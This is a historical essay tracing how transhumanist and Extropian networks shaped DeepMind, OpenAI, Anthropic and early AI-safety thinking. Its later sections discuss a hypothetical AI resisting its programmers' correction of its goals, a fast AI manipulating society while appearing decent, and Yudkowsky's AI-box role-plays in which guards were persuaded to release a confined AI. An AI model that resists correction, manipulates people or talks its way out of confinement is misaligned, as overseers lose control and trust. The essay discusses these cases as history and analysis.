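# How futurist and transhumanist networks influenced AI companies and early AI safety

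## What these networks were and how their influence can be traced

From the late 1980s onward, several small, overlapping groups of futurists argued about what would happen once machines became smarter than people. Many of them were transhumanists, who want technology to free people from limits such as ageing and death. During the 1990s, one of their main meeting places was the email list of the Extropians, a libertarian and strongly optimistic transhumanist group based in California. Over the next three decades, some of these groups' members, donors and readers founded, funded or joined the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others set up the first organisations that tried to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

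The Extropians' mailing list was never large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, contains about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, so probably hundreds of people at most wrote in any one month. Yet their subjects now appear in the missions and securities filings of very large companies. OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), repeated the mission and described a possible future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the American public, gives Anthropic's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also tells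 investors that such systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage that Ortutay (2026) quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

The ideas may have travelled from the mailing lists to the companies with people and money, or anyone who builds more and more capable machines may eventually arrive at them independently. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, long before the lists existed. Securities filings are an imperfect guide to a company's beliefs, because companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, but length is weak evidence of conviction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include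 human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) offers a better clue, noting the company's acknowledgement that people "within our organization" share the concern. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

### Terms

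**Transhumanism** is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, calls it a life philosophy, a cultural movement and an area of study, according to *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (Jeffrey, 2025), a dissertation that draws on interviews with transhumanists. *Transhumanism*, by the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), gives machines a more central role and describes the core idea as the belief that minds consist of information, which a computer could carry as well as a brain.

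The **singularity** is a predicted point when machines smarter than people make change too fast to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word in a 1993 essay.

**Superintelligence** means a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The term refers only to ability, so such a mind may or may not be conscious or friendly towards people.

**AGI**, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can. Companies define it differently. OpenAI's Charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

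An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential, so an event could qualify without killing anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, once a member of the Extropians' mailing list, gave the phrase this meaning in a 2002 article. The journal that published it was originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

In this history, **AI safety** means the research and policy community that grew up around preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favor a broader definition that covers all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They concede that many people in the field treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal, and that a separate community usually studies these subjects under the name of AI ethics. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects who collaborates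 with whom and whom the public and politicians regard as experts.

**Effective altruism** is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. It took shape around 2010, with global poverty as an early priority, and later ranked AI risk highly. Its membership overlaps with the rationalist community, a group of readers and writers that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. Yudkowsky had also been a member of the Extropians' list.

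### The main organisations

| Organisation | Dates | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foresight Institute | from 1986 | Californian nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology and other future technologies |
| *Extropy* magazine, later also the Extropy Institute | 1988–2006 | Home of the Extropians and their mailing list |
| World Transhumanist Association | from 1998 | International membership body; Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce co-founded it |
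| Singularity Institute | from 2000 | Nonprofit around Yudkowsky; Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005–2024 | Bostrom's research centre at Oxford University |
| LessWrong | from 2009 | Online forum of the rationalist community |
| DeepMind | from 2010 | London AI company; Google bought it in 2014 |
| Open Philanthropy | from 2014 | Grantmaker with money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna; renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 |
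| OpenAI | from 2015 | AI company that began as a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | from 2021 | AI company that former OpenAI employees founded |

The early bodies were tiny beside the later ones. Jeffrey cites an estimate of about 5,000 members worldwide for the transhumanist association.

### The sources and how they mislead

Mailing-list archives are the best record of what someone thought on a particular day. On 7 September 1998 the programmer Hal Finney replied to a message from the economist Robin Hanson, who had reported that he and More both disputed Vinge's claim about timing. In another message from the same debate, Finney (1998) suggested that people might predict some behaviour of a vastly superior intelligence, much as ants can predict some of ours. The exchange makes it hard to describe the Extropians as sharing a single set of beliefs.

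People who read a list without posting leave no trace in its archive, and a future donor may be one of them. The old Extropian archive stops about a year and a half before its successor starts, and most of the links in it are dead. The roll of famous members in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which includes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, is copied from Wikipedia and doesn't show how much any of them wrote. Some lists were closed to outsiders. *LIST: Singularitarians* announced a restricted list whose founders wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". It dated the launch to Sunday, 11 March 1999, but that day was a Thursday, so even documents from the time need checking.

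Archived web pages, mostly from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, show what an organisation told the public and roughly when its account changed. They can correct later histories. Farman, for instance, writes that the World Transhumanist Association emerged in 1998 from the dissolution of the Extropy Institute, but the institute's own closing notice dates from 2006. The pages do not show whether staff believed what the organisation said, and the archive may not have saved copies from the weeks that matter.

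Funding is better documented. American nonprofits file annual tax returns that list their income, officers and highest salaries, and several large funders publish databases of their grants. These records show when payments were made and how large they were. However, the public versions of most public charities' returns omit donors' names, and the returns do not include private investments in companies. Funders also like to support people who already agree with them, so a grant to a group that worries about AI may be a result of that worry rather than its cause.

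Court exhibits come closest to showing outsiders how a decision was made. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, put private emails among the founders into the public record. The founders wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. But lawyers chose those emails to win a case, so a damaging message may appear without the phone call that explained it.

Journalists' interviews can supply motives, which the written record rarely does, but hindsight distorts them. Someone who now runs a successful AI company has reason to remember having foreseen how AI would develop. An executive seeking good relations with governments may prefer to forget an early enthusiasm for cryonics.

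Ethnographers spend time among a group and watch how its members talk, recruit and quarrel. They can see when only a few dozen of a group's thousands of nominal members turn up. But they can study only small numbers of people, and they often have to keep them anonymous. Once a researcher has disguised the speakers at a meeting, nobody else can check whether one of them later made a grant. Interview studies have a related weakness, because they rely on people's own accounts. Jeffrey's chapter on the transhumanists' history as they tell it, for example, is better evidence of how they see their past than of what happened.

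Network studies can cover thousands of people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who has written papers with whom, on the reasoning that co-authorship is a direct sign of collaboration, while citations are noisy because people cite work they dislike or have barely read. The full network would have been too sparse to analyse, so the researchers dropped everyone with only one paper in the data, which left 4,564 authors, about 22% of the total. That choice is defensible, but it may also have removed people who crossed between safety and ethics once and left.

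A network map cannot show whether one person persuaded another. Hanson once organised an online debate about Vinge's idea and printed the whole invitation list in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Its 34 names include Good, Minsky, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and Hal Varian, who later became Google's chief economist. A careless analyst could link the singularity to Google through Varian, even though the list shows only that he was invited.

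### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about these ties falls into four grades. The weakest is contact, followed by shared vocabulary, then money or jobs. The strongest, and the only one that establishes influence, is a decision that would have gone differently without the tie.

An invented case shows the difference. In 1998 a programmer, Dana, makes contact with Orrin, an essayist who fears runaway machines, by replying to him several times on a mailing list. In 2009 Dana starts a software company, Larkfield, whose website warns of "runaway minds", Orrin's favourite phrase. They now share vocabulary, though both may have picked it up from the same novel. Two years later one of Orrin's donors buys a tenth of Larkfield, and Orrin's former assistant takes a job there. Dana will now listen to the donor, but the donor may have invested only to make a profit.

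Then Larkfield's board prepares to license its software to an arms manufacturer, and the minutes record a majority in favour. The donor threatens to sell their stake and say publicly why, two directors change their votes, and the deal does not go ahead. The connection did change a decision in this case, unless the manufacturer had already decided to withdraw and the deal would have failed anyway.

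A case can meet a higher grade without meeting the lower ones, since an essay can change a stranger's career without any meeting or payment. The top grade also requires documents about options that were not pursued. Organisations seldom keep these, so a strict reader will miss some real influence. That seems better than overstating influence, because so many people in these networks knew each other that contact can easily be mistaken for cause.

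By this standard, the words "existential risks" in Anthropic's filing are only shared vocabulary. The company's unusual structure is more promising evidence, because someone had to choose it. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. The founders, through a special share, hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to stockholders. To credit the older networks with this design, one would need to know what the founders would have set up without their influence.

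### How claims about the future raise money

People can also have influence without winning an argument. The sociology of expectations, a field that emerged in the mid-to-late 1990s, studies how claims about the future attract money and allies. Its scholars ask what people do because of a forecast, not whether the forecast is accurate. They call expectations "performative", meaning that they help bring about, or prevent, the thing they describe.

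Jeffrey, who applies the approach to transhumanism, describes the usual sequence. Someone points to an opportunity and promises that a technology will transform it. Investors and colleagues accept the promise and commit money and reputation to it. The people who made the promise are then obliged to deliver or explain themselves. Because modest claims attract little funding, promoters tend to exaggerate, which builds disappointment into the process. Jeffrey also quotes Bostrom's remark that forecasters have often placed machine superintelligence about twenty years away, near enough to command attention and far enough off for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible.

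A forecast of disaster can attract staff and funding and justify a new institute, just as a forecast of abundance can. This helps in understanding groups that made both kinds of forecast, sometimes about the same machine. It is less helpful for judging how much any one group mattered, because AI investors heard promises from many sources, including chip makers and their own analysts.

Scholars of transhumanism disagree about how influential it has been. Farman holds that it gained reach and power alongside Silicon Valley, and that prominent people at companies such as Google and SpaceX are "associated with" it, a phrase that could mean anything from knowing transhumanists to sharing their beliefs. Jeffrey takes seriously the influence of the movement's visions on research and funding, but finds the movement so loose that it has remained close to marginal.

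## 1986–1999: the Foresight Institute, the Extropians and their mailing lists

Some of California's first transhumanists came from a campaign to settle space. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, warned that industrial growth could not continue indefinitely on a finite planet. Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, proposed escaping those limits by building huge colonies in orbit. Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics company in Tucson, Arizona, took up the idea and incorporated the L5 Society in August 1975. L5 is a point about equally far from the Earth and the Moon where a colony could hold its position relative to both. According to the National Space Society, the L5 Society's successor, the Hensons sent their first newsletter to O'Neill's mailing list and to people who had signed a sheet at a Princeton conference.

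Eric Drexler, then a student at MIT, started a seminar on space colonies in January 1975. He became Gerard O'Neill's first research assistant on the subject and later an active member of the L5 Society's board, according to the National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier*. Drexler then became interested in building at the molecular scale. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies.

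Friends moved between these causes together. According to IEEE.tv's *Keith Henson*, Drexler persuaded Henson in 1985 of the merits of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Henson soon wrote for the Extropians' magazine, and Farman reports that many others from L5 joined the Extropians' institute.

### Foresight's strategy for a dangerous technology

Drexler thought assemblers might cure disease and end scarcity. He also thought they might give a government overwhelming military power, or escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves. He rejected a ban because rival states would continue in secret and a country that abstained would only lose its lead. Instead, he wanted people to expect the technology, help responsible people develop it first, and use the years before it arrived to debate the dangers and design defences.

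Foresight ran conferences on nanotechnology from 1989. In February 1999 it and a sister organisation held a workshop in Monterey, California, which produced draft safety guidelines. The central rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in the natural environment. A designer could meet this rule by making the machine depend on a fuel that doesn't occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. The guidelines were voluntary, and agreeing to them had not yet required anyone to give anything up, because replicators could not yet be built.

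The historian Patrick McCray calls O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers". They paired a sweeping picture of the future with enough engineering to make it credible, then promoted both to the public, investors and officials. *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, a Times Higher Education review of McCray's book, notes that both men believed they had refuted *The Limits to Growth*. The Science History Institute's review, *A Future Without Limits*, says they treated the Club of Rome's warning as a challenge.

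Foresight was good at getting attention. *My Visit to the Foresight Institute* (2006) reports that its stored press clippings, going back to 1986, filled two tightly packed file drawers. The paper concludes that this coverage, along with interest from investors, prepared the ground for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government programme that began in 2000. That is plausible, though the clippings show only that people had the chance to read about the idea. Foresight gained little control over the field it had helped to make famous. The programme's money went mostly to chemistry and materials science, and its leaders kept their distance from Drexler's assemblers.

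### More, Bell and the Extropians

Max More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol, studied at Oxford and was the first person in Europe to sign up with the cryonics company Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. There he and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, printing 50 copies of the first issue, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000). According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, Bell coined the title as an opposite to entropy, the tendency of things to run down, and More defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order and vitality. The Extropy Institute followed in 1990, and the book chapter *The Subculture* names the futurist FM-2030 as its third founding member.

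More also wrote the group's creed. In the early 1990s it had five principles:

- Boundless expansion: people should accept no permanent limit on lifespan, intelligence, wealth or territory.
- Self-transformation: they should keep improving themselves through reason and experiment.
- Dynamic optimism: they should expect success and act on it.
- Intelligent technology: they should use science to overcome the limits that nature has set.
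- Spontaneous order: they should prefer the order that arises from voluntary exchange to anything a central authority plans.

The fifth principle, spontaneous order, made the group libertarian as well as transhumanist. For instance, More proposed to address pollution by letting people own the air and the oceans. By version 3.0 of his *The Extropian Principles* (1998), "practical optimism" had replaced "dynamic optimism" and "open society" had replaced "spontaneous order".

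The Extropy Institute was tiny. It had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed its mailing list, when McClellan (1995) profiled it in *The Tomorrow People* for the British newspaper the *Observer*. Its headquarters was an office upstairs in More's apartment. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) advertised American membership at $30 a year. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers, which is hard to reconcile with so few members unless most subscribers never joined.

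Journalists gave the Extropians a much bigger audience. Ed Regis profiled them for *Wired* in October 1994 in "Meet the Extropians", and according to Keep and Douglas's *The Origin of Tech Species*, hardly anyone outside the group had heard of them before. Max More told the list in *BOOK/SOC* (1997) that he had gone to the magazine's anniversary party that January and found "quite a few fans" in its offices. The reporters enjoyed the group's invented surnames and special handshake. McClellan also noticed that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas, so an engineer could encounter them without going through the Extropians.

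### The mailing list as a society

The programmer Perry Metzger started the list in 1991 and soon handed it over. It was private until 1996, partly so that members could speak freely without their employers finding out, according to More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*. In the same exchange a member complained that anything of value from those years was "essentially lost". The archive that researchers use today starts in 1996. (It includes a racist email from Bostrom, which became a public scandal in 2023.)

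In 1993 the Extropians' list was busier than that of the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted to protect privacy with encryption. The two groups shared many members. The Extropians' list managers tried to reduce noise by rating posters and limiting how much each could write. Tim May, a former Intel physicist, recalled these measures in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (May, 1996) as "cures that were worse than the problem". He and Metzger had both left the list by early 1994. Soon afterwards, its automated weekly report counted only 24 messages from 21 people (*Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded to the cypherpunks by Wilson, 1994).

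Members gained standing mainly by writing. Hanson was known for "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed claims. Hal Finney explained electronic cash in a 1993 issue of *Extropy* that also carried an essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec, according to the contents list in Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*. Credentials mattered less than at a university. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager, could argue for days with Nick Bostrom, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, and expect a serious reply to every paragraph.

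Yudkowsky was also impatient with a culture that rewarded talk. In November 1996 members discussed contacting someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, but nobody did until Yudkowsky wrote to the person directly. He explained that the concept of "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to the group (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*).

Some members also met in person. *PARTY* (Whitaker, 1994) invited Extropians, cypherpunks and "other fellow travellers" to a house in Cupertino on the night before the institute's first conference. Moravec had a paper in that conference's proceedings, and Marvin Minsky gave the keynote at the second, in 1995. In May 1998 More split the list in two so that paying members could discuss strategy without defending the basics to newcomers. He ended the announcement, *META* (More, 1998), by saying he was about to leave for a Foresight meeting.

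For most pairs of people on the list, the archive is evidence of little more than contact, so it is easy to exaggerate how close they were. Goertzel had only "a few intellectual exchanges" with Yudkowsky and Minsky. The one Extropian he knew well was Sasha Chislenko, a Russian émigré and computer scientist he worked with.

### From Good's explosion to Vinge's singularity

The central argument about machine intelligence was older than the list. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published it in 1965:

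1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

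Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it would probably be built in the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge restated the argument at a NASA symposium in March 1993, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after, then asked whether people could guide events so as to survive. He thought superhuman intelligence could arise in several ways, including from computer networks or from people enhancing their own brains. He doubted Good's proviso. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a reprint of the essay, he argues that such a machine would no more be humanity's "tool" than people are the tools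 of rabbits. He expected change so fast and strange that it would form an "opaque wall across the future".

Moravec supplied a way to estimate when computers would match the human brain. *Extropy* reviewed his book *Mind Children* in its second issue, according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*, and in 1998 he published a revised calculation in the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The calculation starts from the retina, the part of the nervous system whose function engineers understood best. About a million fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in the image roughly ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to produce each such signal, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec extended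 the trend in computer prices and estimated that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina, and it covers only hardware. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, which collects contributions to the 1998 debate that Hanson organised, Chislenko objected that if researchers could model a small insect's intelligence and then got computers a million times faster, they would have "a lot of very fast insects".

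Hanson's own contribution attacked the explosion itself. He pointed out that people who expect one tend to imagine an engineer making itself 1% smarter, over and over, and to assume that the task never gets harder. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose the first 1% takes a year. If the task stays equally hard, the second improvement takes 1/1.01 of a year, the third takes 1/1.01², and the total is

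1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 years.

Infinitely many improvements would fit into 101 years. If instead each improvement is 1% harder than the last, every step takes a full year and intelligence grows by 1% a year. If each is 2% harder, progress slows down. Hanson thought difficulty usually rises, because people make the easiest improvements first. For example, computers had made chip engineers far more productive, but progress in chips hadn't sped up because chips had become harder to design.

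Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same feedback. He wrote that a "seed AI" that could rewrite its own code might run through the whole process in a fraction of a second, even if it started out far less capable than a person. Hanson's examples don't settle the question because they all concern people and economies, which cannot rewrite themselves that fast, but Yudkowsky had no examples.

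More sided largely with the sceptics and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He observed that humans already had human-level intelligence and had not yet built anything smarter. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, all of which take time.

### Were they simply optimists?

The Extropians' archived posts include some very dark predictions, but McClellan's article introduced the group as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". Keep and Douglas are harsher, and accuse More of presenting an unwillingness to foresee harm as a virtue. There is plenty of evidence for this view, since optimism was one of the Extropians' five principles and More told McClellan that eco-activists often exaggerated visions of doom on purpose.

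In September 1996 Hanson suggested that the police would hunt down an AI that misbehaved. Bostrom (1996), in *Re: Thinking about the future*, replied that this might work for a machine a little cleverer than a person, but that one that thought a million times faster could manipulate a whole society by subtle suggestion while seeming "a perfectly decent machine". He thought that such a machine, if malicious, would more likely than not be able to annihilate humanity within decades. Eric Watt Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, agreed that it could but doubted that it would want to, because almost any other project would go better with human cooperation. Forste also wondered about "being an ostrich" and asked for counterarguments.

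David Musick offered one two months later in *Transforming Ourselves* (1996). His machines value efficiency and feel no malice, but they notice that human bodies use a great deal of matter and energy to produce very little thought. They would worry no more about destroying people than builders worry about bacteria in the soil. Musick saw no realistic way to prevent such machines from developing, and advised people to transform themselves quickly enough to keep up. He added, "Someone please convince me that my reasoning is incorrect."

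Others accepted that people might disappear and did not much mind. Moravec told an interviewer in 1993 that humans would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", which Goertzel found disturbing. Yudkowsky warned readers of the 1998 debate that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He believed that moral questions probably have true answers and that a superintelligence would find them. If it exterminated people, he thought, it would have a reason they would accept if they were as intelligent.

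Bostrom argued with him about this on the list in December 1998. In a message on 4 December, *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that people already know some moral truths, such as that torturing innocents for fun is wrong. He argued that if the survival of people now alive also matters, it would be right to wait a year when the delay would greatly improve everyone's chances.

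Yudkowsky (1998) answered that delay would make things worse. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop, though they might "get run over trying to slow it down". He also thought it reckless to build a fixed concern for human survival into an AI. Two such values might conflict, or a programmer might define "human" too rigidly and trap people in endless, unchanging lives. He estimated about a 1% chance that imposed values would lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination.

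Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that a mind can recognise what is good without wanting to do it, so its designers have to give it that desire. He proposed a moral system that valued human survival and let people overrule its other laws by democratic vote. If the designers got it wrong, he wrote, "possibly we're fucked." He wanted people to get involved early and steer the technology's development. This resembles Foresight's strategy for nanotechnology, although the exchange contains no evidence that he took the idea from there.

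In 1998, Yudkowsky feared that a machine would carry out a badly specified value literally, and he used this as a reason not to try specifying values. The same fear later became one of the main concerns of AI safety.

So it is wrong to describe the Extropians as simply optimists, at least from 1996. These posts don't show how common the worry was, and the lost posts from the list's private years may have been more optimistic or just as anxious. The best evidence of the general mood is a complaint by Bostrom. In August 1998 he wrote in *Re: Doomsday Argument is Overemphasized* (Bostrom 1998) that he would like to see risks and downsides "attain a much more prominent place within transhumanism", which suggests that they did not yet have such a place.

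*A double feature on the Extropians*, which draws on the archive, argues that members had already covered a surprising amount of the modern debate about AI risk by 1996. They used arguments from Good and Vinge, who could both reach an audience without the list. It is also common to overstate the Extropians' influence, as The Last Invention's podcast *The AI Doomers* does when it traces the whole debate to them.

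When Bostrom made his complaint in August 1998, he could also raise the subject in the World Transhumanist Association, which he and Pearce had founded earlier that year as a home for transhumanists of any politics, with an academic journal. He expected it to spend its first years on education, including educating transhumanists themselves. He kept using the Extropians' list and announced his paper on existential risks there in 2001.

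In September 1999, Yudkowsky asked the list who had founded the Extropy and Foresight institutes, where their first funders had come from and what their charters contained (*History of ExI and Foresight?*, 1999). "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he wrote. The Singularity Institute opened the following year.

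## 2000–2005: the Singularity Institute turns from building AI to making it safe

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, provided the Singularity Institute's first funding. He, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, on the website Timelines. The couple had met on the Extropians' mailing list. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) told the list that she had subscribed since the end of 1998 and had been "just a lurker" apart from a few posts. A search of the archive for active members would therefore probably miss her.

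Yudkowsky had wanted to hasten the Singularity since at least 1996, when he announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). The essay offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" On 1 January 2000 he posted a schedule, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). It centred on a "seed AI", his name for a program that makes itself more intelligent by rewriting its own code. He wanted one by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted AI to arrive first and prevent the catastrophe.

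The plan called for volunteers to write the core software in the open, as they had with Linux, and for "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" to pay for the rest. Yudkowsky was ready to evade regulation, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. Once the institute existed, he marked much of this as obsolete because he now thought a small private team could do the job. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a leading Extropian, asked whether the institute meant to do research or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

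### When Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky had told Bostrom in 1998 that a superintelligence would discover what was right and act on it. In a series of autobiographical essays in 2008, he described how he lost this belief. *That Tiny Note of Discord* traces his first doubt to 2000. He reasoned that even if there were no moral truths for a superintelligence to find, some people would still prefer that it didn't kill them. He thought Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would probably be one of them. Yudkowsky didn't want Atkins to have reason to regret his donation, so he started working out how to write a fallback morality into a machine.

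Documents from the time fit this fairly well. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) released a first draft on 18 April 2001 and reminded readers that he had begun it the previous September as a small subpaper, which had since grown to twice the length of the paper it was meant to belong to. In 2004 he wrote that he had needed until the age of twenty to admit the problem existed, and he turned twenty-one on 11 September 2000. If Atkins was already funding the institute when the doubt came, it came in the roughly six weeks between the founding and that birthday. This date deserves little weight because it depends on two recollections, but the middle of 2000 looks about right.

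In its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file these returns after the year ends, so the wording doesn't prove what the founders intended in July 2000.

The date he gave up the old belief entirely is harder to establish. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Friendly AI was still only a contingency plan in 2001, and he meant the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money. *My Naturalistic Awakening* places the full break after a paper he drafted in 2002, and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes him looking back at his old designs in late 2002. But he admits he is unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year". One reader who remembered the period replied that most of it had happened about a year earlier.

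*Creating Friendly AI*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in June 2001, partly supports the view that he already treated unsafe AI as more than a contingency. It runs to more than 200 pages, says that the future of humanity is at stake, and calls for a first version with no irrecoverable errors. Yet it also dismisses stories in which a machine grants a wish disastrously as mostly anthropomorphic. The record suggests that his view changed in two steps. In 2000 he accepted that somebody had to design for safety, and by about the end of 2002 he had concluded that his earlier designs would have killed everyone.

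Yudkowsky had rejected Bostrom's objections to the old belief on the mailing list in December 1998. By his own account, a donor changed his mind two years later without saying a word. If that is accurate, his connection to the donor changed his decision, but the evidence is his own memory eight years afterwards.

### Why intelligence and goals can come apart

The argument that Yudkowsky eventually accepted is short. Take a program that chooses its actions like this:

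1. A model predicts how the world would turn out after each available action.
2. A scoring rule, or utility function, gives each predicted world a number.
3. The program takes the action with the highest number.

A more intelligent program does the first step better, finding more options and predicting their results more accurately, but its scoring rule stays the same. If someone put a minus sign in front of that rule, the same program would work towards the worst world instead of the best. It might correctly predict what people would call right, but this would affect its choice only if the rule gave credit for it. Philosophers now call this independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis.

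Yudkowsky applied the argument to his own 1997 design and concluded that it would have converted everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". Presumably it would have kept collecting these tools without ever finding a goal to use them for.

Roko, a commenter on the 2008 essay, objected that not every mind works this way. He wrote that his own didn't, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to settle into this form. Yudkowsky agreed that people are not maximisers of this kind but stood by the insight. Both points can be right. The possibility of one brilliant machine that is indifferent to people is enough to refute the claim that every superintelligence will be good, but the three steps don't establish how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

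### What a Friendly AI had to preserve

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it has advanced beyond human intelligence. Goertzel and Foresight Institute chairman Drexler, both from the older networks, endorsed the text on its first page. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), also appeared on the website of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

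Yudkowsky thought people wasted time arguing about which rules to give a machine. He imagined a planet where the main political dispute is over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A machine that understood that shared goal wouldn't need a rule about left or right, because it could look up the accident figures. He therefore cared less about the content of a machine's morality than about whether it could learn morality and, above all, whether it would want to.

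Self-modification makes this difficult. Suppose an AI runs a city's traffic with the goal of minimising car crashes, and its programmers then realise that they forgot pedestrians and propose a new goal that covers both. The AI judges the proposal by its current goal. A version of itself that also protected pedestrians would sometimes accept an extra crash to save a pedestrian, so the AI has a reason to resist the change. The same tendency would protect a correct goal and an incorrect one equally well through any number of rewrites, and Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would make errors.

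His solution was for the AI to treat its current goals as an uncertain estimate of what it should aim for, and its programmers' statements as evidence about the true target. Such an AI would treat the news about pedestrians as information about that target. It had to stay open to correction through every rewrite, even as its intelligence and its picture of the world changed drastically.

He also insisted on designing for the worst case. He wrote that someone building a toll bridge should assume half the predicted traffic when estimating revenue and ten times the predicted traffic when calculating how strong to make it. For AI, this meant assuming that a machine might go from modest ability to superintelligence within hours, acquire advanced nanotechnology, and become impossible to switch off. These assumptions made the problem much harder than it would be if progress were slow, as Hanson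 and More expected.

In one passage, Yudkowsky considered the objection that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, would turn the solar system into computers and kill everyone in the process. He replied that the story frightens people because they all know this would be unfriendly, and that a machine that fully understood human judgement might need no special safeguard. His reply overlooked that a machine could understand human judgement perfectly and still ignore it. By 2004 he was telling such stories as warnings himself, including one about an AI trained to make people smile that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

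In March and July 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether people could keep an AI locked up by playing an AI that had to persuade a volunteer, over a text link, to release it. Both volunteers did, and so did a third in 2005. He kept the conversations secret, so others cannot judge whether his arguments were strong or his volunteers unusually willing. Still, the three releases show that having a person guard an AI is not much of a guarantee that it will stay confined.

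### Extrapolated volition

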